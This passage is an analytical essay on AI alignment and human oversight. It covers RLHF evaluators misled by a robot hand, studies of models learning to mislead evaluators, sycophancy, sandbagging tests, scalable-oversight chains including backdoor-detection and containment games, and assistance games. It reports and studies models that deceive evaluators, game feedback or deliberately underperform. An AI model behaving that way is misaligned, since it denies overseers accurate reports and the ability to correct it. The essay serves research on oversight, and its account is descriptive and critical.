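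Even on the strong version, the evidence doesn't divide people neatly into experts for whom a model is aligned and novices for whom it isn't. The very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the system's suggestion was wrong. If being aligned with someone requires that they reliably catch the system's failures, that system wasn't aligned with them either. A defender of the account would do better to treat alignment as a matter of degree and to specify the task and the kinds of failure.

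## What does a model learn when its human evaluator misreads it?

By the time the engineer and the beginner start using the coding agent, other people have already judged a lot of its work, and their judgements have helped shape how it behaves. So how well people understand an AI can matter before it has any users.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to imitate their judgements. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant way to stop language models from reproducing the harmful or biased text in their training data. RLHF suits qualities that people recognise easily but can't define precisely, such as how sincere an apology sounds.

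RLHF assumes that people's combined judgements are a good guide for training. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers don't report how much their evaluators agreed. Even agreement wouldn't show that the judgements were right, because ten people who watch the same misleading video may all reach the same wrong conclusion.

### The robot hand

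In an experiment that Dario Amodei and others described in 2017, evaluators judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to learn to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, and the evaluators gave it positive feedback.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, offer a mathematical account of such mistakes. (Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge unaided.) They describe an AI's behaviour as a list of features, each present to some degree, and use three lists of numbers:

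- λ lists the features the behaviour really has.
- ε lists the features the evaluator believes it has.
- R lists how much the evaluator values each feature.

To find the value of a behaviour, one multiplies the strength of each feature by its value in R and adds up the results:

true value = λ · R

feedback = ε · R

Lang and Forré use the term "human belief model" for a model of the evaluator's mental model. It consists of the features, the true strengths, the beliefs, and any limits on what R could be.

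Suppose the features are "ball grasped" and "hand in front of ball", in that order, and the evaluators care only about grasping, so R = (1, 0). With these illustrative numbers, the robot hand's trick looks like this:

| | Ball grasped | Hand in front of ball | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hand did (λ) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What an evaluator at the misleading angle believes (ε) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| What an evaluator with a side view believes (ε) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

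The two evaluators want the same thing and judge the same movement, but one rewards it and the other doesn't, only because they have different beliefs about what the hand did.

Developers usually combine feedback from many people. Suppose 7 in 10 evaluators see the hand from the misleading angle, so hovering in front of the ball earns an average reward of 0.7. Suppose also that the hand's attempts to grasp the ball succeed 60% of the time and visibly fail otherwise. Trying to grasp then earns only 0.6, so training favours hovering. If only 4 in 10 evaluators had the misleading angle, hovering would earn 0.4 and training would favour grasping. What the hand learns therefore depends on how many evaluators misread it and how hard it is to grasp the ball.

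The hovering hand learned to do something its evaluators didn't want, and their ratings encouraged it. This doesn't mean it was trying to fool anyone. As Christiano says, we can't simply infer a system's motives from what training rewarded.

### Why evaluators misread an AI

Lang and Forré distinguish two reasons why an evaluator's beliefs may be wrong. She may not see everything the AI did, as with the robot hand, where a second camera would help. Or she may see everything but lack the skill to judge it, in which case a better view would not help. For example, someone can read every line of an attempted mathematical proof without being able to tell whether it is correct.

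They also describe two experiments in which a program played the evaluator. In one, the program couldn't distinguish the AI reaching a diamond, which was good, from the AI reaching a ghost, which was bad, and the AI learned to approach the ghost. In the other, a language model changed a file without the evaluator detecting it, so that an incomplete checklist seemed complete. Replacing the human evaluator with software therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the software has its own ε.

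An evaluator's limited view can also lead an AI to waste effort. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an earlier paper on the same problem, proves that feedback based on partial observations can produce deceptive or "overjustifying" behaviour. An AI overjustifies when it gives something up to make a good impression. For example, a coding agent might fill a simple program with progress messages because its evaluators doubt any work they can't see.

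### Learning from mistaken feedback

A developer who knows what an evaluator believed can apply the feedback to the behaviour the evaluator thought he saw. The evaluator who watched from the misleading angle believed the hand had grasped the ball and gave a 1, so the developer can conclude that grasping is worth 1.

From the feedback, she knows only that R = (1, ?), where 1 is the value of grasping the ball and the unknown number is the value of hovering in front of it, which is what the hand really did. One more video could settle this. If the evaluator correctly sees the hand hovering and gives the video a 0, then R = (1, 0). A video in which he believes the hand is both in front of the ball and holding it would also work. If he gives that video a 1, subtracting the 1 for grasping leaves 0 for being in front.

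More generally, suppose two candidates for the evaluator's values, R and R′, fit all the feedback equally well. Then

ε(o) · (R − R′) = 0

for every observation o that the evaluator judges. This does no harm if the two candidates also agree about the value of everything the AI could really do, that is, if

λ(ξ) · (R − R′) = 0

for every possible behaviour ξ. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when this always holds, because the feedback then determines the true value of every behaviour. They prove that a model is complete if the evaluator's beliefs "linearly cover" the possible combinations of features. This means that one can build every combination the AI could produce by adding and subtracting multiples of the beliefs the evaluator forms.

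The music school's beginner would be a less helpful evaluator. He never considers whether a website exposes customers' records, so the strength of that feature in his ε is always 0. He would give the same ratings whether he hated leaks or didn't mind them, so even a million more ratings of finished websites couldn't show the developer how bad he would consider a leaking website.

The developer could ask the beginner about something he does understand. In Lang and Forré's framework, the observations can be simulated situations that the developer uses to learn the evaluator's opinion, as well as the AI's own work. If she describes a stranger reading the pupils' phone numbers, the beginner will presumably rate that very badly. She can then penalize the agent's websites for leaks, including the websites he liked.

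Knowing something about R in advance can also help. If the developer already knows that the evaluator minds leaked addresses exactly as much as leaked phone numbers, she can infer his opinion of one from his opinion of the other.

This complicates the argument for the overseer-relative account. The beginner misreads the agent badly, but his feedback can still teach it the right thing if someone else understands how he misreads it. An overseer may therefore not need to understand the AI well to teach it through feedback, as long as someone else understands the overseer well.

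### When nobody knows exactly what the evaluator believes

A developer probably won't know exactly which features an evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model can replace the true one. They say a model "covers" the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. If the covering model is also complete, the developer can use it to work out the evaluator's values.

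For example, the developer might describe the robot's behaviour with the features "fingers closed on ball", "ball lifted" and "hand in front of ball". The evaluator thinks only about whether the hand grasped the ball, which he judges half by whether the fingers closed on it and half by whether it was lifted. If the developer's description is right about both what the hand did and what the evaluator believed it did, she can translate her three features into his terms without knowing in advance how he defines grasping.

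But she now has to find three unknown values instead of two. If the hand sometimes closes on the ball without lifting it, she needs feedback that distinguishes closing from lifting. A more detailed model is more likely to cover the evaluator's beliefs, but it is also harder to make complete.

Lang and Forré suggest getting the features from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. Researchers have found that simple linear translations can turn some of the internal activity of language models into concepts people recognise. Lang and Forré hope to adapt such a model so that its internal representations mimic an evaluator's beliefs. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper, and it rests on strong assumptions:

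- *A known or covered belief model.* The developer must know how the evaluator's beliefs relate to what the AI really did, or have a model that covers this.
- *Values that add up.* The value of a behaviour is the sum of the values of its features. A feature that is good only in combination with another needs an entry of its own.
- *Exact feedback.* In the main theory, the evaluator gives an exact value for each observation. Real evaluators often just choose the better of two answers, which Lang and Forré discuss separately.

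The assumption about the belief model is the most important, because a wrong belief model can leave a developer worse off than taking the feedback at face value. Suppose an evaluator has the side view, sees the hand hovering and correctly gives a 0. A developer who wrongly thinks the evaluator had the misleading angle will conclude that grasping the ball is worth 0.

It also requires knowing λ, the true features of the behaviour. In a simulation, a program can look up where the ball is. But if someone already knows that a website exposes its customers' records, telling the evaluator may be simpler. Methods that give evaluators AI assistance try to do this. Lang and Forré's proposal would be more useful where a foundation model represents the fault internally but no person has noticed it.

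### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to look right instead of being right. The study used two small models that are now very old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

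The experiments on questions used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The evaluators' judgements correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49).

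Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the feedback training.

| Before → after feedback training | Questions, reward from similar arguments | Questions, reward from general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in evaluators' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
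| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. In one setting, the evaluators made mistakes 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. People checking programs spent slightly longer on those written after the training (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the mistakes.

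After training, the model that answered questions invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The model that wrote programs produced code that was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. One program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program the model wrote before training.

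*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later reported serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information for the model to answer the question. The reward models received no passages at all, so they had no way to check whether the model's answers were right.

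Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer base model and giving both the model and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. They didn't repeat the human part of the study or rerun the other two versions.

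The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

The critique also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, where researchers from the original study replied that cutting text is common in popular training tools, and that they hid the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The second point is partly convincing, because a person in a hurry may judge an argument mainly by how it sounds. But the evaluators in the study could look at the passage, and training a model to answer questions about text it hasn't seen is hard to defend.

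The question-answering results are therefore poor evidence about normal training. They are better evidence about cases where the model usually can't get the right answer and the evaluator can't tell whether it has, as with the clumsy robot hand. The new run suggests that training can teach a model to answer correctly when it and its evaluator have the information they need. Neither experiment shows how much the evaluator's skill matters, because Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different skill.

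### Newer models

More recent work suggests that feedback can still reward the wrong things. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase, but misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims increased by 4.2% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%.

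*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how people's preferences can tilt the reward, and then the model, towards uncritical agreement. An evaluator who mistakes agreement for accuracy would have this effect. So would one who knows the difference but likes the model to agree with her, though that would be a problem with R rather than ε. Better information about what the model did would help only the first evaluator.

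These results don't show how common the problem is in the strongest models of late 2026. The Redwood Research post attributed similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mainly to training that rewarded work for looking good. This diagnosis is plausible, and the author used the models heavily, but didn't test it by training the same model with different evaluators.

### The evaluator and the user

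Evaluators in training and users in deployment both judge an AI's work, but an evaluator's mistakes can affect more people. If the beginner overlooks a leak in his website, his own customers suffer, whereas an agent whose evaluator overlooked leaks during training may build leaking websites for all its users.

The evaluator and the beginner also learn different things. Wen and colleagues note that the ratings that companies use often come from anonymous people who spend about a minute on each one. The beginner will use his website for years and may eventually hear from an angry parent, but by then the model will already have been trained on the evaluator's rating.

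Suppose an untrained coding agent makes 100 obvious and 100 hidden mistakes per 1,000 websites, and training removes 90% of each kind of mistake its evaluators notice. Beginner evaluators notice only the obvious kind, while engineers notice both. After training, all users catch the remaining obvious mistakes. Users who are engineers also catch 80% of the remaining hidden ones, while beginners catch none.

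| Mistakes missed per 1,000 websites (invented figures) | Beginner using the agent | Engineer using the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners rated it in training | 100 | 20 |
| Engineers rated it in training | 10 | 2 |

A beginner using the agent trained on engineers' ratings misses fewer mistakes than an engineer using the agent trained on beginners' ratings. So expert raters can partly make up for a user's lack of expertise. The figures may make the agent trained on beginners' ratings look better than it is, because they assume that training doesn't affect hidden mistakes. If hiding a mistake is easier than avoiding it, training could turn obvious mistakes into hidden ones. Some developers try to avoid this by training models to produce work that is easier to check.

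Someone who thinks alignment belongs to the model can accept all of this. The evaluator's beliefs help explain how the model came to behave as it does, but once training ends, the model behaves that way for every later user. A robot hand that has learned to hover will still hover for a user who can see it from the side.

This seems right about what a model tends to do. If the engineer and the beginner have identical copies of an agent, the same evaluators' mistakes shaped both copies. The strong version of the overseer-relative account requires a difference between the copies that depends on who is using them now, and their training history can't provide one.

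Training doesn't always end at release, however. Chandna and colleagues distinguish between feedback from hired evaluators and feedback from users, and say that training on users' feedback has led real products to mislead people. When a company trains its next model on its customers' ratings, the customers become evaluators too. If the beginner gives a leaking website five stars, he helps shape the agent that the engineer will use next.

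## Can any human be the overseer of an AI that surpasses them?

In every example so far, somebody understood the coding agent well enough to oversee it, even if the beginner didn't. Suppose its successors become so capable that nobody understands them that well. The strong version of the overseer-relative account implies that these systems would be aligned with no one, however hard they tried to help, because nobody could anticipate, check and correct them.

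A defender of the strong version could accept this. But then making a well-meaning AI more capable could end its alignment without changing its aims, and improving those aims could not restore it. The same problem arose with the opaque benefactor, but here it would apply to every sufficiently advanced system. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to revise the strong version by changing either what the overseer must predict or who counts as the overseer.

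UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well today. But they depend on features of current systems that may not last, such as reasoning in text that people can read.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopaedia article setting out Yudkowsky's view, argues that as an agent gets smarter, we can become less sure of its actions and more sure of their result. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers weren't that good at chess, so they couldn't have foreseen its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried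 to write about a superhumanly intelligent character and was told by an editor that nobody could write that story.

You can predict the result of a chess game without building that prediction up from predictions about the moves. The article illustrates this with a hypothetical second program, RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You then have the same expectations about both programs' next moves, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has merits you missed.

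This uncertainty about moves has limits. A person can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can outplay them. Even in chess, the argument shows only that a weaker player can't predict every move. Most players can still see when a queen is under attack and has to move.

An overseer doesn't need to predict each of an AI's actions. If she did, no AI could be aligned with anyone it surpassed at anything. A chess program, for example, couldn't be aligned with a child who enjoys playing against it but can't predict its moves.

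### A good driver with the wrong destination

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. He can make that prediction only if he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

A passenger's confidence that a driver will get where he is heading is no evidence that he is heading to the right place, because a kidnapper who plans well and knows the city will reach his destination just as reliably. This problem hardly arises in chess, where the rules settle what counts as winning. But a coding agent might aim to build a safe website or just to satisfy the customer, and a beginner who sees that the website looks fine can't tell which aim the agent had.

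Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that an agent's aim is what she wants, and it achieves its aim 60% of the time, whatever that aim is. Then there is a 54% chance (0.9 × 0.6) that it does what she wants and a 6% chance that it succeeds at something else. If a new version achieves its aim 99% of the time, these figures rise to 89% and 10%. She is better off on average, but nearly all of her remaining doubt is about the agent's aim.

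Arbital suggests that people could infer an agent's goal from the results it has produced so far. This helps, but several goals may fit the same record. A saboteur, for example, may work honestly until it finds a target worth the trouble. The article also notes that people may know a very capable agent's strategies better than its goals. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried power efficiently without knowing whether the power was for a hospital or a weapon.

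An overseer who knows an AI's aims and abilities has a mental model of it, though a very abstract one. The strong version can therefore allow for AIs that outplay their overseers. But it then depends mostly on the overseer knowing what the AI is trying to do, which is also what Christiano's definition is about.

### Predicting what it won't do

An overseer can sometimes predict an AI's limits without knowing its moves or its goal. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. An engineer may not know how an agent will design a database but still be sure it can't send emails, because she never gave it access to an email account.

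Some researchers try to build such limits into the AI or its oversight. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes agents that provably stay open to human correction, but whether training instils the right values still depends on the training data and how well the training generalises. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weaker overseers held a stronger agent's violations to 9.7% and 10.9% in two tests where the target was 10%. The method's guarantee assumes that somebody can tell after each step whether a violation occurred.

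An AI's limits are probably the most useful thing for an overseer to predict, because they can hold even if she is wrong about its aims. An agent that always stops when told to is safer than one that doesn't, whatever it is trying to do. But limits only prevent harm, and only the kinds that somebody thought to rule out. An AI that always did nothing would respect every limit, but nobody would call it aligned for that reason.

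### An overseer with an assistant

The other way to revise the strong version is to count a person together with their tools as the overseer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, and includes monitoring tools in an overseer's capacity. On this view, an AI that surpasses every unaided human could still have an overseer.

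Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, argues in *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* that people need specialised AI assistants to oversee AI that surpasses them. His main reason is that a fault can be hard to find but comparatively easy to confirm. For example, it may take millions of attempts to discover when a coding assistant inserts malware, but once someone has found a case, others can check it. He also thinks an assistant can be good at oversight without being generally superhuman. Transluce trained a small model to describe the parts of a neural network, and it did this better than GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model.

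Steinhardt proposes judging an assistant by whether people who have used it can accurately answer questions about the AI they are overseeing. This is very close to what the overseer-relative account requires, because the assistant succeeds by improving the overseer's mental model of the AI and isn't meant to replace it.

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a 2026 proposal, explains how to train one. Suppose someone wants to know when a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs badly. A short program can test this:

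1. Generate 20 tasks of some kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. Give each task to the model twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation.
3. Have another AI rate the replies from 0 to 10.
4. Report whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

Transluce wants to collect about 100,000 such programs, many adapted from published research, and run each on about 10,000 inputs. The assistant would learn to predict some of a program's outputs from the others. A person could then tell it that the ratings fell by more than 1.5 points, ask which kinds of task would produce that result, and run the program to check its suggestions.

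The engineer could use the same method to ask whether her agent builds less secure websites for people who sound like beginners. She wouldn't need to predict the agent's behavior on her own or trust the assistant's answer without checking it.

This is still mostly a plan. *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) announced initial results in September, including assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. It is not yet known whether these assistants give people the accurate mental models Steinhardt hopes for.

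### Who understands the assistant?

Because the engineer now depends on the assistant, the strong version requires her to be able to model it too. She could have a second assistant check the first, but then she would have to understand the second. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a similar recursion in organisations that delegate verification to AI. The recursion ends with a human reviewer, because a person remains accountable, and that reviewer has limited time. Better AI may not ease the reviewer's job, because its errors would be rarer and inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors.

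Transluce answers that a person can run the code. This works well when the assistant claims to have found something. If it suggests a request that makes the agent expose customers' records, the engineer can send the request and see whether the agent exposes them. But if it reports that no such request exists, she has nothing comparable to run and has to trust that it searched well. She also has to trust the program's measurements. In the sandbagging test, an AI rates the replies, so a lower score shows only that this AI rated them worse.

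*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) is more pessimistic about checking. It argues that a reviewer must already know the correct analysis, or work it out independently, to find an error in a general-purpose AI's analysis. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the engineer doesn't need to know how she would have protected the customer records herself to test whether a stranger can open them. The claim is more plausible for work that has no such test, such as advice on whether the music school should open a second branch.

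The best recent evidence on assisted overseers is discouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Some people worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from a Sonnet model, or worked through subtasks that a Gemini model had mostly filled in. The researchers took the most common answer from each group of three people:

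| Correct answers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, three suggestions from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions, subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong alone | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong alone | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Help from an AI made people more accurate where that AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Someone who could always tell whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided humans would have scored 78.0%. People therefore knew things that Sonnet didn't, but the assistance tended to hide this. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, also found that subtasks didn't make people better at detecting deception.

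These assistants were general-purpose models that offered answers, unlike what Transluce proposes. But the results show that giving a person an AI assistant doesn't necessarily improve oversight. If the assistant and the system under review share a blind spot, the pair may be worse at finding it than the person alone.

### How far can a chain of overseers reach?

Perhaps the assistant needn't be as capable as the system it helps to oversee. A person could oversee a modest AI, which could oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how well this would work by having language models of different strengths compete in four games that represent oversight. It measures ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a 9% chance of winning.

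When the system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% for judging a debate, 13.5% for identifying a hidden culprit in a party game, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated attempt to contain an AI. These figures assume the best number of links in the chain, and they fall as the gap grows. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

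A chain has smaller gaps between its links, but every link has to hold. With the Elo formula, we can compare one step of 400 points with two steps of 200, assuming that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability:

| Chance that oversight succeeds | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has an advantage in the game | 9% | 6% |
| The overseer has a 400-point advantage | 50% | 58% |

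So the extra link helps only when the game favours the overseer. It therefore matters a great deal whether Steinhardt is right that confirming a fault is easier than finding one. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified. They simulated single steps of oversight and calculated the rest. The players were also early models instructed to play a part, so the percentages are poor guides to any real system.

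Other evidence is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which a debate between capable models raised weaker judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but the gains shrank or vanished in other settings.

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic studied a weak model training a stronger one and measured how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full potential the training closed. Methods tuned by two human researchers closed 23% of the gap, and a method developed by copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97%. But when Anthropic tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic also warns that AI researchers might eventually produce an "alien science" that people can't verify, in which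 case the regress would apply to the methods of oversight as well as to the assistants.

The regress doesn't have to be endless, though. People rely on pregnancy tests without understanding the chemistry, because somebody has compared the results with known cases. The engineer could likewise try her assistant on agents whose faults she already knows. She would predict that it finds faults without predicting how, much as Deep Blue's programmers predicted that it would win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* similarly argues that an agent designing a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. But people were able to find the known faults, so such tests are weaker evidence about faults that nobody could recognise.

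### The ants and their humans

All of this assumes that the overseer could at least say what a good result would be. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that people could do this for an AI that was to us as we are to ants. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with their interests. "Aligned" here means that the humans do what the ants want by the ants' own concepts. He assumes that the alignment works technically and asks whether the ants should be pleased with it. The chapter consists largely of seven imaginary memoirs by ant-aligned humans:

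| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Carry out tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never study disease, and colonies die of one |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them near colonies in order to kill them |
| Study the world in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and go on building bridges |
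| Only give the ants information | They can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection |
| Use their own theories, but only take actions the ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Do anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They fill other planets with people working to protect the ants, who can never leave Earth |
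| Do what the ants would want if they understood | A council of humans argues about whether ants would like to travel near the speed of light |

The memoir about recognisable actions is the hardest for the overseer-relative account to handle. In it, the humans take only actions that their ant overseers can understand, and the ants die of a disease the humans could have treated. We can always make a powerful AI easier to oversee by forbidding actions its overseer wouldn't understand, but this may rule out most of its benefits. In the final memoir, the humans are free to help, but the ants no longer oversee anything. The council can't ask the ants about space travel, and Conitzer doubts there is even a fact about what they would want.

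The music school's beginner is much better off than the ants. Someone can explain a leak to him in terms he understands, as Lang and Forré's belief models require, and he will know at once that he minds it.

People also have general concepts that cover things they have never imagined. Yudkowsky observes that someone from the eleventh century wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house. But she could ask for a cool house and tell whether she had got one. People may be able to judge much of what they want from AI in the same way, without understanding how the AI produced it. Conitzer's worry applies most strongly when we understand the results so poorly that we couldn't say whether we wanted them even after seeing them.

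It is also unclear whether any AI will surpass us as far as we surpass ants. Conitzer considers the possibility that people, with a lot of effort and help from AI, could always learn enough to weigh in on its decisions. He doubts that we can be confident of this, since quantum physics already seems near the limits of human understanding. He thinks a more realistic worry is AI that far exceeds us in some respects, such as speed or engineering, but not in all. Our concepts might well be adequate for stating what we want from such an AI.

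### What survives

The weak version of the account survives easily, since a person's understanding of an AI matters no less when the AI is smarter.

The strong version fails if it requires the overseer to predict the AI's moves, because it would then exclude every system that is better than its user at something. A more defensible version requires the overseer to have good reason to expect the AI to pursue acceptable results and respect certain limits. She may use assistants to get those reasons if she also has good grounds for relying on the assistants. The same AI might then have a competent overseer when it builds websites but not when it gives advice that nobody can test.

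Even this version implies that an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants is aligned with nobody. If "aligned" means "fit for this person to rely on", that conclusion is a reasonable warning, and it doesn't imply that the AI intends to harm us.

Christiano's definition has the same problem, because the ants have no wants about antifungals or spaceships that anyone could try to satisfy. Conitzer suggests that the answer may depend on whether moral realism is true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, a superintelligent AI might discover them and act well without our guidance, but what is right may not be what any of us wanted.

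## Who should adapt, the AI or the person?

Suppose the music school's beginner and the coding agent are a bad fit because the agent never asks him who may read the customer records. The developer could change the agent to ask, or somebody could teach the beginner to raise the subject himself.

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) use the term "bidirectional alignment" for both options in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Aligning AI to humans means training, steering and customising AI according to what people specify. Aligning humans to AI means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. They based this framework on a review of 411 papers, most of them published between January 2019 and January 2024.

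"Aligning humans to AI" may sound like teaching people to want whatever the AI gives them. The definition partly rules this out by including criticism, but the worry is reasonable. A later tutorial, *Human-AI Alignment* by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), lists four roles for people: designers, overseers, collaborators, and subjects whom an AI may persuade or manipulate. If a chatbot talks someone into trusting it, that person has adapted to it too. An overseer needs to change her beliefs about the AI, but she can do that without changing what she wants from it.

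*Co-Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which both sides adapt at once and reports a 46% improvement in how well they worked together. But programs stood in for the humans, so the result doesn't show how much real people would learn or how much adapting they would tolerate.

### Working out what someone wants

One way to change the AI is to train it to find out what the person wants. Researchers study this with assistance games, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced under the name in its title. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

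R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ is the person's goal, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Since both get the same reward, it benefits the person to teach and the robot to learn.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters can reward an answer that has fooled them. Rating answers one at a time also discourages a model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, so the model gets no reward for fooling the person.

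They tested the idea in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. The assistant helped a player build a house without seeing the plan, which was one of more than 10^400 possible plans. When the assistant made the walls too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant removed the others at that height. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house they finished from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

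A coding agent trained this way might ask the beginner about the customer records instead of picking an option itself. But the developer needs to know the true goal during training to calculate the reward. In Minecraft, the developer can compare the house with a plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in coding, the goal could be a set of tests that the program should pass. The beginner wouldn't think to write a test for leaked records, so someone else would have to add one.

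### Is the person teaching or just acting?

To infer a person's goal from their actions, a robot has to assume something about why they act as they do. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that sees a woman walk on the pavement. The robot knows that this is allowed, but not whether walking on the grass is allowed too.

A "literal" person takes any good route, so if the grass is allowed, she walks on it half the time. A "pedagogic" person is trying to teach the robot, so if the grass is allowed, she always walks on it to make this clear. Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that the grass is forbidden, then sees her on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that she is literal, becomes 67% sure. A pedagogic robot, which assumes that she is teaching, becomes certain.

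Each robot is right about one kind of person and wrong about the other. Milli and Dragan prove how the four combinations rank, though some may tie:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | Second | Best |
| Literal person | Third | Worst |

The proof has three steps. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot does. Second, the pedagogic person by definition does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. Third, the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so the pairing of a literal person with the pedagogic robot ranks last.

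So seeing a lesson where there isn't one does more harm than missing a real one. For example, the beginner doesn't mention privacy in his request. An agent that assumes he chose every word to inform it may conclude that he doesn't mind who reads the records. That would be a fair inference about the engineer, who knows privacy is a question, but the beginner's omission isn't evidence of what he wants.

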